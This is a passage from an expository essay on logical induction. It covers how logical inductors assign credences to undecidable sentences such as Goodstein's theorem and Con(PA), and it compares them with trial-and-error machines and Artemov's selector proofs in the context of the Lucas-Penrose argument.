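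The proportion of true sentences can fail to converge even when the credences are sensible. Suppose the first sentence states that a particular digit of π is even, the next ten all state this about a second digit, the next hundred about a third, and so on, with every digit so remote that no fast method can predict whether it is even. An inductor gives each sentence a credence of about 50 per cent, which seems right. But if the digit behind a block of a billion sentences is even, nearly all the sentences up to the end of that block are true, and a later, larger block may reverse this. The inductor's record then looks terrible on most days, although nobody could have done better without a way to predict the digits.

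Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80 per cent" predictions come true too rarely can raise the average by giving 80 per cent to a few things she is sure of. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, *unbiasedness*, which covers any subset of the sequence that an efficient rule can pick out. The rule gives the sentence for day i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the prices so far, and the weights must add up to infinity. The bias after n days is the weighted average error:

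bias = Σ w_i · (P_i(φ_i) − score of φ_i) / Σ w_i, summing over days 1 to n.

The theorem is that the bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and that if it converges, it converges to 0. The bias is guaranteed to converge to 0 if the weights pick out only days that are far enough apart for a fast program to work out the previous verdict before the next credence is due.

Suppose sentences priced at about 60 cents turn out to be theorems 80 per cent of the time. A trader can spread a dollar across many of these sentences, wait until the deductive process has settled them all, and collect about $1.33. By repeating this, it would exploit the prices.

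The trader profits when Γ proves or disproves the sentences it has bet on, which never happens for independent sentences. The theorems would be false without the condition that Γ decides every sentence. An independent sentence and its negation both score 0, since Γ proves neither, but the inductor's credences in them add up to about 1, so at least one of those credences must stay well above 0.

### An independent sentence never reaches 0 or 1

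The basic result for independent sentences is the *non-dogmatism* theorem. If Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) is less than 1, and if Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) is greater than 0.

Suppose Γ does not refute φ but its price tends to 0. A trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25, then 12.5, and so on. It buys infinitely many shares for less than a dollar in total. Since Γ never refutes φ, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth a dollar. The trader's net worth therefore has no upper bound and never falls below −1 dollar, so it exploits the prices even if no share ever pays out. If Γ does not prove φ but the price tends to 1, a trader can similarly exploit the prices by selling one share above 50 cents, one above 75, one above 87.5, and so on.

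The trader's possible gains are unlimited only if the price keeps falling toward zero. If the price settles at a millionth of a dollar, the trader stops after buying nineteen shares, and its possible gains are limited. Non-dogmatism is therefore compatible with any positive limiting credence, however small.

The theorem also concerns only the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if its credences are changed on finitely many days. It would still satisfy the criterion if every credence were set to 0 on day 23, for example. So an inductor may be certain of an independent sentence for a while, but not in the limit.

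### Simple sentences get more room

The *Occam bounds* limit how close to 0 or 1 the credences can come when we consider all independent sentences together. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. For each inductor there is a positive constant C such that every independent sentence φ satisfies

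C · 2^−κ(φ) ≤ P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^−κ(φ).

Each extra bit of complexity in an undecidable sentence halves the guaranteed minimum distance of the credence in it from 0 and 1. This bound is named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

The lower bound holds because otherwise a single trader could exploit the prices. The trader sets aside 2^−κ(φ) dollars for each sentence φ, and the restriction on programs keeps the total to at most a dollar. (No program can compute κ exactly, but the trader can use estimates that improve as it finds shorter programs.) If there were no suitable C, then for every number m there would be some unrefuted sentence priced so low that the money set aside for it buys m shares. Those shares are worth m dollars in some plausible world, so the trader's possible gains have no limit, while it never risks more than a dollar in total.

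The bounds give almost no information about the credence in any single sentence, because C can be arbitrarily small. But they do limit how quickly credences can shrink as sentences get more complex.

Theories with infinitely many axioms need a separate guarantee, because an inductor that gave each axiom an even chance, independently of the others, would give the whole theory probability zero. The *uniform non-dogmatism* theorem rules this out. If a program can list a set of sentences and the set is consistent with Γ, the limiting credences give positive probability to the sentences all being true. For example, an inductor that starts with only the rules of logic gives positive limiting probability to the axioms of ZFC, the standard theory of sets, all being true, provided that ZFC is consistent.

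### Fitting independent sentences together

Credences in independent sentences must also respect the logical relations between them, and not only in the limit. Suppose a fast program writes out a group of k sentences for each day, and Γ proves that exactly one sentence in each group is true. Then, for all large n, the credences on day n in that day's k sentences add up to nearly 1. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling the whole group, even if Γ never settles which sentence is true. The same holds for more complicated relations. If Γ proves that exactly three of seven sentences are true, the seven credences approach a total of 3.

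These relations can spread an error from one sentence to many. Let φ be Goodstein's theorem, and let ψ_n be the sentence "φ, and n + 1 = 1 + n". PA proves that each ψ_n is equivalent to φ, so the credence in ψ_n on day n approaches P_∞(φ), which is less than 1. If P_∞(φ) is 70 per cent, the inductor gives about 70 per cent to infinitely many true sentences. So if we scored independent sentences by their actual truth, no inductor over PA could be calibrated on every efficiently computable sequence.

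### Certainty in the limit is the same as provability

Limiting credences are coherent, so if Γ proves φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1. By non-dogmatism, if Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) is less than 1. Combining these gives an exact equivalence:

P_∞(φ) = 1 if and only if Γ proves φ.

Similarly, P_∞(φ) = 0 if and only if Γ refutes φ.

Lucas's first premise is that the sentences a machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal theory. If an inductor produces a sentence as true only when its credence in that sentence tends to 1, the premise is correct and the theory is Γ. Gödel's theorem then applies as it does to a machine that lists proofs, so the inductor never becomes certain of Con(Γ), even in the limit. An answer to Lucas based on logical induction therefore has to rely on credences that stay below 1 and explain why a credence of, say, 95 per cent in an independent sentence would be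 well founded.

### The criterion does not fix the number

With a small change to Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, we can make its limiting credence in a given independent sentence any fraction we choose between 0 and 1. This makes an explanation harder to find than it would be if every inductor reached the same limiting credence.

Suppose we want an inductor whose credence in the independent sentence φ tends to 70 per cent. We add one trader to TradingFirm, the algorithm's combination of all efficient traders. When the price of φ is p, the new trader orders 0.7 − p shares, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above. At 50 cents, for example, it pays 10 cents for a fifth of a share, and gains 10 cents if φ is true or loses 10 cents if φ is false.

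1. Take a weighted average of the day's result, with weight 0.7 on the case where φ is true and 0.3 on the case where it is false. At 50 cents this gives 7 − 3 = 4 cents. In general, the average is (0.7 − p)² dollars, which is never negative.
2. MarketMaker keeps the whole firm's gains to a dollar, and the other traders together can lose the firm at most 2 dollars. So the new trader can never be more than 3 dollars ahead in any plausible world.
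3. Because φ is independent, there are always plausible worlds where it is true and others where it is false. The new trader is at most 3 dollars ahead in both, so the daily averages from step 1 can never add up to more than 3 dollars. They must therefore shrink to 0, and p must tend to 0.7.
4. The new trader's average result is never negative and its gains never exceed 3 dollars, so its losses cannot exceed 7 dollars in any plausible world. This is too little to cancel another trader's unlimited winnings. The algorithm therefore still prevents every efficient trader from exploiting the prices, and its credences form a logical inductor.

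The argument works for any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. One inductor over PA can therefore become 99.9 per cent confident of Goodstein's theorem, and another 99.9 per cent confident that it is false, although both become certain that it holds for each particular starting number. The method fails for a theorem of Γ, because eventually no plausible world makes the theorem false, and the new trader's losses are then unbounded.

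We can extend the method to any finite list of sentences by giving a positive fraction to each combination of truth values that Γ allows, with the fractions adding up to 1. For a finite list, the criterion therefore requires little more than coherent credences that avoid 0 and 1.

### Which limits are possible?

Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two inductors over the same deductive process is always an inductor, and Scott Garrabrant showed in *The set of logical inductors is not convex* (2016) that it isn't. In his example, each sentence says that its own price under the first inductor is below 50 cents. The first inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. The second inductor can't be exploited even by traders with much more computing time, enough to calculate the first inductor's prices, so its prices approach 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. The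 average therefore approaches 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones. An efficient trader can exploit the average by buying the sentences priced near 75 cents and selling those priced near 25.

PA settles every sentence in this example, and the two inductors agree about each of them in the limit, so the example doesn't show which limiting credences are possible. In a comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, Eisenstat asked whether a mixture of two limits is always the limit of some inductor. A reply argued that it is not always one. Every inductor is a program, so one can number them all, but there are more ways to mix two different limits than there are whole numbers. Some mixtures are therefore not the limit of any inductor. The discussion did not settle whether every mixture in computable proportions is a limit.

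In *Universal Inductors* (2016), Garrabrant asked a different question about how much inductors can disagree. For any two inductors over the same theory, is there a positive constant such that the first's limiting credence in every sentence is at least that constant times the second's? If so, their credences could differ a thousandfold on one sentence and a millionfold on another, but each pair of inductors would have some maximum ratio. Garrabrant left the question open. A yes would still allow the opposite conclusions about Goodstein's theorem, where the credences differ by a factor of 999.

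### What would a correct credence be?

For some independent sentences, there may be no correct answer. For example, we could add a symbol b to the language of PA without giving it any meaning, and the sentence "b" would then be independent. A credence of 50 per cent in "b" would be no more accurate than one of 30 per cent, though it might seem more natural.

An inductor's initial credences matter less if we use a series of such symbols to record observations. Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning an inductor on an independent sentence always gives an inductor over the theory with that sentence added as an axiom. They also show that the limiting credence in any finite series of observations is at least some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction gives it. Two inductors that start with different expectations can therefore both learn from the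 data.

Goodstein's theorem is different because it is true, so the correct credence by that standard is 1. No inductor over PA reaches 1, and the criterion does not favour inductors that come close. Checking more starting numbers does not force the credence up either, since the inductor that gives the theorem 0.1 per cent still becomes certain, in the limit, of every individual case.

This combination is coherent because PA has *nonstandard* models, which contain extra objects that behave like numbers but come after all the ordinary ones. In some of these models, the statement holds for every ordinary number but fails for an extra one. A contributor to the forum discussion *Updating on the observations "ϕ(n) for all 0≤n≤N"* explains that a logical inductor cannot determine whether its sentences are about the ordinary numbers or a nonstandard model. Its limiting credence in Goodstein's theorem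 is the weight it gives to the models where the theorem is true, and the betting criterion barely constrains that weight.

If PA is sound, every inductor over PA also gives probability zero to the set of all arithmetical truths taken together. Suppose this set had positive probability. Then some finite list of truths would together be less than twice as probable as the whole set. Conditional on that list, the limiting credence would be above one half for every truth and below one half for every falsehood. A program that ran the inductor could then settle on the correct answer to each arithmetical question after finitely many revisions. But by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, arithmetical truth is too complex for any program to do this. Uniform non-dogmatism does not apply, because no program can list all the truths.

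One could instead judge an inductor's credences by what a stronger theory proves. ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem, so an inductor over ZFC becomes certain of it in the limit. The calibration theorems apply to that inductor's credences in all the sentences ZFC settles, but they guarantee nothing about the credences of an inductor over PA in sentences that ZFC settles and PA does not. Mathematicians who accept Goodstein's theorem usually do so because they accept the principles used to prove it. An inductor given those principles as axioms would also become certain of the theorem, but if the enlarged theory is consistent, it has independent sentences of its own, and the criterion leaves the inductor's credences in those sentences just as open.

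## Can another kind of machine do better on its own consistency?

If PA is sound, it proves of each particular proof from its axioms that the proof does not end in a contradiction, but it neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), which covers all the proofs. An inductor over PA therefore becomes certain, in the limit, about each proof, while its credence in Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A much cruder machine gets Con(PA) exactly right, though it has trouble reconciling this belief with others. The logician Sergei Artemov argues that guesses and probabilities are unnecessary because PA already proves its own consistency.

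### Believing a theory until it fails

On day n, the crude machine checks the first n proofs from a theory's axioms. If none of them ends in a contradiction, it outputs "consistent". Once it finds a contradiction, it outputs "inconsistent" on that day and every day after.

If the theory is consistent, the machine's answer is correct from the first day. If the theory is inconsistent, the answer is wrong until the machine's search reaches a contradiction and correct from then on. The machine is therefore correct in the limit about every theory, including the one that describes its own proofs, and it changes its answer about each theory at most once. Gödel's theorems permit this because the machine doesn't prove that any theory is consistent and never marks its answer as final.

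In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently worked out how much a machine can do in this way. Putnam called a property a *trial-and-error predicate* if a program can keep answering yes or no, changing its answer only finitely often and ending on the correct one. The program doesn't have to signal which answer is its last. These are exactly the properties that arithmetic can define in both of these forms, "there is an x such that for every y …" and "for every x there is a y such that …", where a program can check whatever follows. Consistency and being a program that halts are both such properties, but truth in arithmetic is not.

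The machine's rule also works for any *Π1 sentence*, which is a sentence stating that every number passes some test that a program can carry out. Con(PA), Goldbach's conjecture and the Gödel sentence G are all Π1 sentences. A machine that believes every Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample ends up believing all the true ones and none of the false ones. If PA is consistent, this machine asserts G and never withdraws it. Lucas's argument doesn't apply to this machine because no program can list the sentences that it never withdraws.

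It is hard to call this recognition, though. The machine is as sure of PA, which mathematicians have used for more than a century, as it is of a new theory whose first contradiction lies a million lines deep. Mercier and colleagues object to all quantities that a program can compute only in the limit, because no stage of the computation shows how close it has come. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They allow that approaching the answer from one side is better. The crude machine does this, since it may retract "consistent" but never "inconsistent". An inductor's credence in Con(PA) can move in either direction and gives no similar sign that an answer is final.

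### A theory that drops its bad axioms

In 1975 Robert Jeroslow extended trial and error from single verdicts to whole theories. San Mauro points out in *Trial and error mathematics* that an ordinary formal theory fixes its axioms at the start, whereas mathematicians sometimes arrive at theirs by trial and error. Jeroslow's *experimental logic* is a computable record of which justifications the machine accepts for which formulas at each time. In the version that Godziszewski presents, a formula is *recurring* if the machine accepts some justification for it at infinitely many times. It is *stable* if the machine accepts one particular justification for it at every time from some point on. The logic is *convergent* if every recurring formula is stable, and its theorems are then the stable formulas.

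*Trial and Error Mathematics I* (2016) studies a related family of systems and proves that their settled theories are also limit-computable. *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (Kaså, 2017) assesses what this kind of long-run provability contributes to the debate about mechanism and whether a machine can know its own consistency.

We can see what it contributes by adapting a construction that Solomon Feferman published in 1960. We list the axioms of PA as A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on. At time t, the machine accepts A_k unless t steps of searching have found a contradiction that follows from A_1 through A_k. It accepts a proof if it accepts every axiom the proof uses. If PA is consistent, the machine never drops anything, and its settled theorems are those of PA.

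PA can prove that the axioms this machine keeps for ever are consistent. Suppose a contradiction followed from them. Its proof would use only finitely many axioms, the last of which we can call A_k. The search would eventually find that proof, and the machine would drop A_k, which contradicts the assumption that it keeps A_k for ever. So the machine, which implements Lucas's "resolve to eliminate contradictions" as a program, can prove that the axioms it keeps for ever are consistent.

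But the machine can't prove that it will keep all the axioms of PA, because Con(PA) would follow. It can prove that it will keep each particular axiom, because PA proves the consistency of every finite part of itself, as Andrzej Mostowski showed. The machine can therefore prove that whatever it settles on is consistent, but it can't prove in general what it will settle on. It is like the mathematician who trusts her own beliefs but can't tell which Gödel sentence to assert. The consistency proof would also work if PA were inconsistent, in which case the machine would end up with fewer axioms.

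### Certainty about every true Π1 sentence

The machine that believes Π1 sentences until it refutes them has no views on more complicated sentences. One might hope to keep its perfect record on Π1 sentences and add coherent credences in everything else. Gaifman, whose conditions define coherence, also proposed a condition in 1964 that would achieve this:

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

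The condition requires the credence in a generalisation to be the limit of the credences in longer and longer lists of its cases. If PA is consistent, it proves every finite list of cases of Con(PA), so each list has credence 1 and Con(PA) must have credence 1 too. An inductor violates the condition because its limiting credence in Con(PA) is below 1. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) explains that, in terms of models, the condition restricts the credences to interpretations in which no extra, unnameable objects can make a generalisation false.

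Mercier and colleagues prove that only one assignment of credences over PA satisfies both coherence and the full Gaifman condition, the one that gives every true sentence 1 and every false sentence 0. Their proof handles one quantifier at a time. If some number passes a checkable test, PA proves this, so the sentence stating it has credence 1. If no number passes, PA refutes every case, so every finite disjunction of these cases has credence 0, and by Gaifman's condition the sentence does too. The credences in the negations follow, which covers the Π1 sentences, and the same reasoning then handles each further quantifier. Since no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, no program can even approach these credences in the limit.

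A weaker requirement is certainty only about true Π1 sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *Gaifman inductivity* and include it among the properties one might want from a good reasoner. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in July 2013 that even this requirement is too strong, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released their report the next year. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), certainty about true Π1 sentences, together with some plausible coherence properties, forces a reasoner to give some short true *Π2 sentences* arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit. Π2 sentences have the form "for every x there is a y such that …", followed by something a program can check. Goodstein's theorem, for example, states that for every starting number there is a step at which the sequence reaches 0.

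The theorem concerns credences that converge and that a program can compute day by day. One can prove it with a sentence about the machine's own beliefs:

1. The diagonal lemma yields a sentence D that is true exactly if, for every k and every day m, there is a later day on which the machine's credence in D is below 1/k. Since a program computes the credences, D is a Π2 sentence. Since the credence in D converges, D is true exactly if that credence tends to 0.
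2. Suppose D is false. Then for some particular k and m, the credence in D never falls below 1/k after day m. The sentence stating this about k and m is a true Π1 sentence, so the machine becomes certain of it. But it implies that D is false, so by coherence the credence in D tends to 0. This makes D true, contrary to the supposition.
3. So D is true, and the credence in it tends to 0.

The machine becomes certain that a true sentence about its own credences is false. If PA is sound, it doesn't refute true sentences, so the machine also violates non-dogmatism. The only coherence Step 2 requires is that when the machine is certain of a sentence, it is also certain of whatever that sentence implies, and it assigns zero credence to any sentence whose negation it is certain of.

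Even if we give up non-dogmatism, we can't have everything else we might want. Garrabrant and colleagues state that computable approximation, coherence in the limit and certainty about true Π1 sentences are already incompatible. If some credences had all three properties, we could go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, always keeping a positive credence in the conjunction of those accepted so far. Mercier and colleagues use this construction to show that coherent credences can at best be computed in the limit. Here it would produce a complete, consistent theory that contains every true Π1 sentence, and a trial-and-error procedure could decide which sentences belong to it.

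Let E state that this procedure answers "no" to E infinitely often. If the procedure settles on "yes", then from some day n on it never answers "no". This claim about n is a true Π1 sentence, so the theory contains it. It refutes E, so the correct final answer was "no". If the procedure settles on "no", then from some day n on it always answers "no", and the same reasoning shows that the correct final answer was "yes". So no such procedure exists.

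A logical inductor is computable, coherent in the limit and non-dogmatic, so it cannot become certain of every true Π1 sentence. It gives up only as much certainty as it must to remain non-dogmatic. It becomes certain of every Π1 sentence that PA proves, and stays uncertain of the true ones that PA leaves open. For example, if a program never halts but PA can't prove this, an inductor keeps a positive credence that the program will eventually halt, though Garrabrant and colleagues show that it learns not to expect this within any given computable time limit.

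For another example, let the sentence D now concern the credences of an inductor over PA, and assume that PA is sound. If the credence in D tended to 0, D would be true, but by non-dogmatism the credence in a true sentence can't tend to 0. So the limit is positive and D is false. Some true Π1 sentence states that the credence in D never again falls below a certain level, and the inductor never becomes certain of that sentence. This seems better than becoming certain of a falsehood, as the machine in Sawin and Demski's theorem does.

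A machine can still be certain of Con(PA) in particular. An inductor over PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom is certain of it, but uncertain of the consistency of its own, larger theory. The theorem rules out a coherent, computable method that reaches certainty about the consistency of every consistent theory.

### Proving every case

Artemov thinks logicians have been asking machines to prove the wrong thing. He disputes the common conclusion that PA can't prove its own consistency, but he doesn't dispute Gödel's second theorem. Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report a proof of that theorem, checked by the program Lean 4, in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*.

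Let Consistent(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every x, Consistent(x)". Artemov (2024) argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that David Hilbert, who launched the search for consistency proofs, instead understood consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation. A proof of consistency then consists of a method for showing that any given derivation contains no contradiction, and a proof that the method always works.

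Artemov calls this a *selector proof*. It has two parts:

- a program s, the selector, which takes a number n and writes out a proof in PA of Consistent(n);
- a single ordinary proof in PA, the verifier, of the sentence "for every x, s(x) is a proof of Consistent(x)".

Mathematicians often reason like this without remarking on it. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) gives the example of complete induction, the principle that if each number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has it. PA has no single sentence that states this for all properties. The textbook proof gives a method for deriving the principle from ordinary induction for any given formula, and PA can verify that the method always works.

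To find a selector for consistency, it is natural to start from the thought that the axioms of PA are true, the rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false. PA can't express this argument, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. But for each n there is a formula Tr_n that defines truth for formulas up to complexity n, where complexity measures how deeply "for every" and "there is" alternate. These are *partial truth definitions*, and a single proof in PA contains only finitely many formulas, so one of them is always enough. Given a number d that codes a proof in PA, the selector works as follows:

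1. It finds a complexity n that no formula in the proof exceeds, and writes out Tr_n.
2. It proves in PA that every axiom used in the proof is true according to Tr_n, and that the rules of inference preserve this kind of truth.
3. It concludes, line by line, that every formula in the proof is true according to Tr_n.
4. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true according to Tr_n. So 0 = 1 is not a line of the proof, and Consistent(d) follows.

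If d doesn't code a proof, a direct check establishes Consistent(d). PA can formalize this whole procedure and prove that it succeeds for every number.

### Why Con(PA) still does not follow

PA thus proves "for every x, PA proves Consistent(x)". To derive "for every x, Consistent(x)" from this, it would need the principle that whatever it proves about these cases is true. PA can prove Consistent(n) for any one number n without the principle, by carrying out the proof s(n) itself. But it would need the principle to cover all numbers at once, and it could then prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out.

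The consistent but false theory PA + not-Con(PA) shows that the two statements are different. According to this theory, some number c codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, yet s(c) is a proof in PA of Consistent(c). These claims don't contradict each other, because if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Consistent(c).

The gap would close if all the selector's proofs used axioms from one finite part of PA, because PA can prove that each of its finite parts proves only true sentences of this kind. Artemov credits this observation to E. Gadsby and concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only *compact* selector proofs, those that stay within a finite part of PA. His own selector is not compact, because longer derivations can contain more complex formulas, and the selector needs ever more axioms and ever more complex truth definitions to reason about them.

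One could also close the gap by giving the machine a rule that lets it assert a generalisation once a program has supplied proofs of all the cases. In 1959 Joseph Shoenfield studied such a rule, a restricted form of the omega rule. It lets the machine derive Con(PA), but the machine's theory is then stronger than PA. Artemov shows that accepting selector proofs, by contrast, adds no theorems to PA.

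### Does this undercut Lucas and Penrose?

Artemov claims that a machine can verify its own consistency. He reads Lucas and Penrose as holding that every consistent machine has a blind spot here, and replies that a machine can't prove Con(PA) because that sentence asserts more than consistency requires.

Selector proofs add no theorems, so they leave much of Lucas's argument unanswered. His mathematician recognises that the machine is consistent and then asserts the Gödel sentence G, which a machine with a selector proof still can't produce. Lucas could accept everything Artemov proves and still say that the mathematician has drawn a conclusion the machine cannot draw.

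Having accepted Con(PA), she will also think that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire observed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of this theory, or of any stronger one. But in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) finds infinitely many true extensions of PA whose consistency PA can establish with selector proofs, though some of the selectors may not be of the kind Artemov would accept. A machine that already has the stronger axioms can also apply the method to itself. If it starts with PA and repeatedly adds the consistency statement of the theory it has so far, each of its proofs uses axioms from some finite stage, and a later axiom states that this stage is consistent. This gives a selector proof of consistency for the whole sequence, although the machine still can't prove the single sentence that states its own consistency.

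A more troubling objection is that a trick selector also satisfies the formal definition. Given a number x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof of Consistent(x). If x does, the selector adds a line to that proof concluding Consistent(x), since anything follows from a contradiction. PA can prove that this always works. The same trick would work for an inconsistent theory, so it can't be evidence of consistency.

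Artemov describes this selector himself and excludes it. He requires the selector to come from a sound informal proof of consistency, which is then formalized to check for hidden assumptions. He adds that the traditional view relies on a similar judgement. PA proves a contrived consistency sentence devised by Rosser, but logicians disregard it because it doesn't express consistency in the right way.

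This is a fair answer to the charge of special pleading, but it weakens the claim about machines. PA verifies that every case has a proof in PA, which is true whether or not PA is consistent, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything. So the assurance has to come from the informal argument, whose central step is that the axioms of PA are true. Somebody has to judge that this argument is sound, and Lucas and Penrose dispute whether a machine could do so. Artemov says that we need only trust a finite certificate instead of infinitely many derivations, but the certificate is itself a proof in PA, so it can't reassure anyone who doubts PA.

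The good selector works even for PA + not-Con(PA), a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency. This theory can use partial truth definitions just as PA does, because it has only one extra axiom and can prove, from that axiom, that the axiom is true according to Tr_n. It therefore has a selector proof of its own consistency, built in the way Artemov recommends. Artemov could correctly reply that the informal argument is unsound here because it relies on a false axiom, but a machine that reasons from this theory cannot discover this.

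Artemov argues that Con(PA) is too strong a formalisation of Hilbert's idea of consistency, because its quantifier ranges over the extra objects in nonstandard models as well as the ordinary numbers, and those objects don't code real derivations. But Con(PA) is intended as a sentence about the ordinary numbers, and read that way it is true exactly if PA is consistent. Nonstandard models explain why PA can't prove the sentence, but they don't change what it means. If they did, "every number is the sum of four squares" would also claim more than mathematicians mean by it. Artemov's historical argument is stronger, since Hilbert did ask for a method that works on any given derivation. But a machine can certify any proof it is given without asserting that all its proofs are free of contradiction.

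### The same gap in an inductor

For each n, PA proves that no PA proof of length n ends in a contradiction, but it doesn't prove the generalisation that PA is consistent. An inductor over PA assigns each of these cases a credence that tends to 1, while its credence in the generalisation tends to a value below 1. The difference is its limiting credence that PA is inconsistent.

Logical inductors give a way to test how much a selector proof contributes. The sentence "for every x, s(x) is a proof of Consistent(x)" is a theorem of PA, so every inductor over PA becomes certain of it. If PA is sound, some of these inductors settle on 99 per cent for Con(PA) and others on 1 per cent. An inductor that settles on 1 per cent is certain that PA proves Consistent(x) for every x and almost certain that PA is inconsistent. Its limiting credences are still coherent, because 99 per cent of its weight is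 on models in which PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, including every Consistent(x). Conditioning on Artemov's theorem would not change these credences, since its limiting credence in the theorem is already 1. To raise its credence in Con(PA), it would need a reason to think that what PA proves is true.

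## What does a logical inductor believe about its present beliefs?

A logical inductor learns what its credences are on the day it holds them, to within a margin of error that shrinks towards zero. The margin can never disappear, because the truth of some sentences about the inductor's credences depends on exactly what credence it gives them.

### How a sentence can mention the inductor's credences

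An inductor is a program, so the claim "on day n, the credence in φ is above 0.7" can be translated into the language of PA. The translation contains the inductor's source code, the number n and the sentence φ. Writing it takes little time because it doesn't require running the program.

PA proves or refutes every claim of this kind, since the record of the run can be checked in PA. But the run may be so long that the deductive process does not list the claim or its negation until long after day n. On day n, the inductor must assign a credence to a claim about the numbers it is producing that day.

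Garrabrant and colleagues offer no guarantee that it will be right about a single sentence on a single day, since it may not yet have learned how the claim relates to its own prices. Their guarantee, the *introspection theorem*, covers sequences. Take an efficiently computable sequence φ_1, φ_2, … and, for each day, an interval from a_n to b_n that a fast program can also compute. Let ψ_n be the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n". Choose margins δ_n, which are positive rational numbers that shrink to 0 and that a fast program can write out. Then there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

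- if P_n(φ_n) is inside the interval and more than δ_n from both ends, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) is outside the interval by at least δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n.

Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.7 and the margin on day n is 1/n. If the credence in φ_n stays at 0.65, the inductor becomes nearly certain that it is between 0.6 and 0.7, and if it stays at 0.75, nearly certain that it isn't. If the credence stays at 0.6995, the theorem doesn't apply on day 1,000, when the margin is 0.001, but it does after day 2,000, when the margin is below 0.0005.

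The proof relies on traders being able to see the day's prices. If φ_n sells for 65 cents, a trader can determine from that price that ψ_n is true, without running the inductor's program. If ψ_n costs only 90 cents, the trader buys a share, waits for the deductive process to confirm ψ_n, and gains 10 cents. If the inductor kept making this mistake, the trader would exploit the inductor. The theorem has margins because the trader's order has to change gradually with the prices, rising from nothing at the edge of the interval to a full share at a distance of δ_n inside.

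The sentences ψ_n also form an efficiently computable sequence, so the theorem applies to them. An inductor that is nearly certain of ψ_n every day becomes nearly certain that its credence in ψ_n is above 0.99, then nearly certain that its credence in that claim is above 0.99, and so on for any fixed number of levels. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues list a version of this as a property one might want in a good reasoner, but they are unsure that it is desirable, partly because it isn't clear where the levels should stop.

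An inductor can also estimate its own credence in φ_n as a number. On day n, it averages its credences in the n sentences "P_n(φ_n) > 0", "P_n(φ_n) > 1/n", and so on up to "P_n(φ_n) > (n−1)/n". With ten such sentences and a credence of 0.65, it should be nearly certain that the first seven are true and the last three false, which gives an estimate of about 0.7. The thresholds get closer together each day, and the difference between the estimate and the actual credence tends to 0.

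### A sentence that is true only if its price is low

For each day n, the diagonal lemma yields a sentence χ_n for which Γ proves "χ_n if and only if P_n(χ_n) < 0.8". So χ_n states "the inductor's credence in this sentence on day n is below 80 per cent". It is false if the inductor is confident of it and true if the inductor doubts it. This resembles the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", but χ_n always has a definite truth value, because P_n(χ_n) is a definite number.

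The *paradox resistance* theorem states that the credence P_n(χ_n) tends to 0.8. The same holds for any other rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. One can prove it with two traders:

1. Suppose the price of χ_n on day n is below 79 cents infinitely often. On each of those days χ_n is true, and Γ proves it. A trader buys a share, waits for the proof, and gains at least 21 cents.
2. Suppose instead that the price is above 81 cents infinitely often. On those days χ_n is false. A trader sells a share, waits for Γ to refute the sentence, and keeps at least 81 cents.
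3. Each trader makes one bet at a time, as in the proof of provability induction, so it would exploit the prices. Each can phase in its orders between 80 cents and its own cut-off, which keeps them continuous. A logical inductor therefore allows neither case.
4. So from some day on, the price stays between 79 and 81 cents. The same argument works for 79.9 and 80.1 cents, or for any narrower range around 80.

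Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you are sure that you will, you should lower your confidence, and if you are fairly sure that you won't, you should raise it. You end up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability below it.

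### Why nobody can profit at 80 cents

Once the price is close to 80 cents, a buyer gains about 20 cents if χ_n is true and loses about 80 if it is false. A seller's gains and losses are the reverse. Both strategies break even when four in five of the sentences are true.

A trader could do much better if it could tell which side of 80 cents the price was on. At 79.9999 cents χ_n is true and the trader should buy, while at 80.0001 cents it is false and the trader should sell. But a continuous strategy orders almost the same amount at two prices that are close enough together. Even if a trader makes its strategy steeper every day, there are always prices on either side of 80 cents at which it orders almost the same amount.

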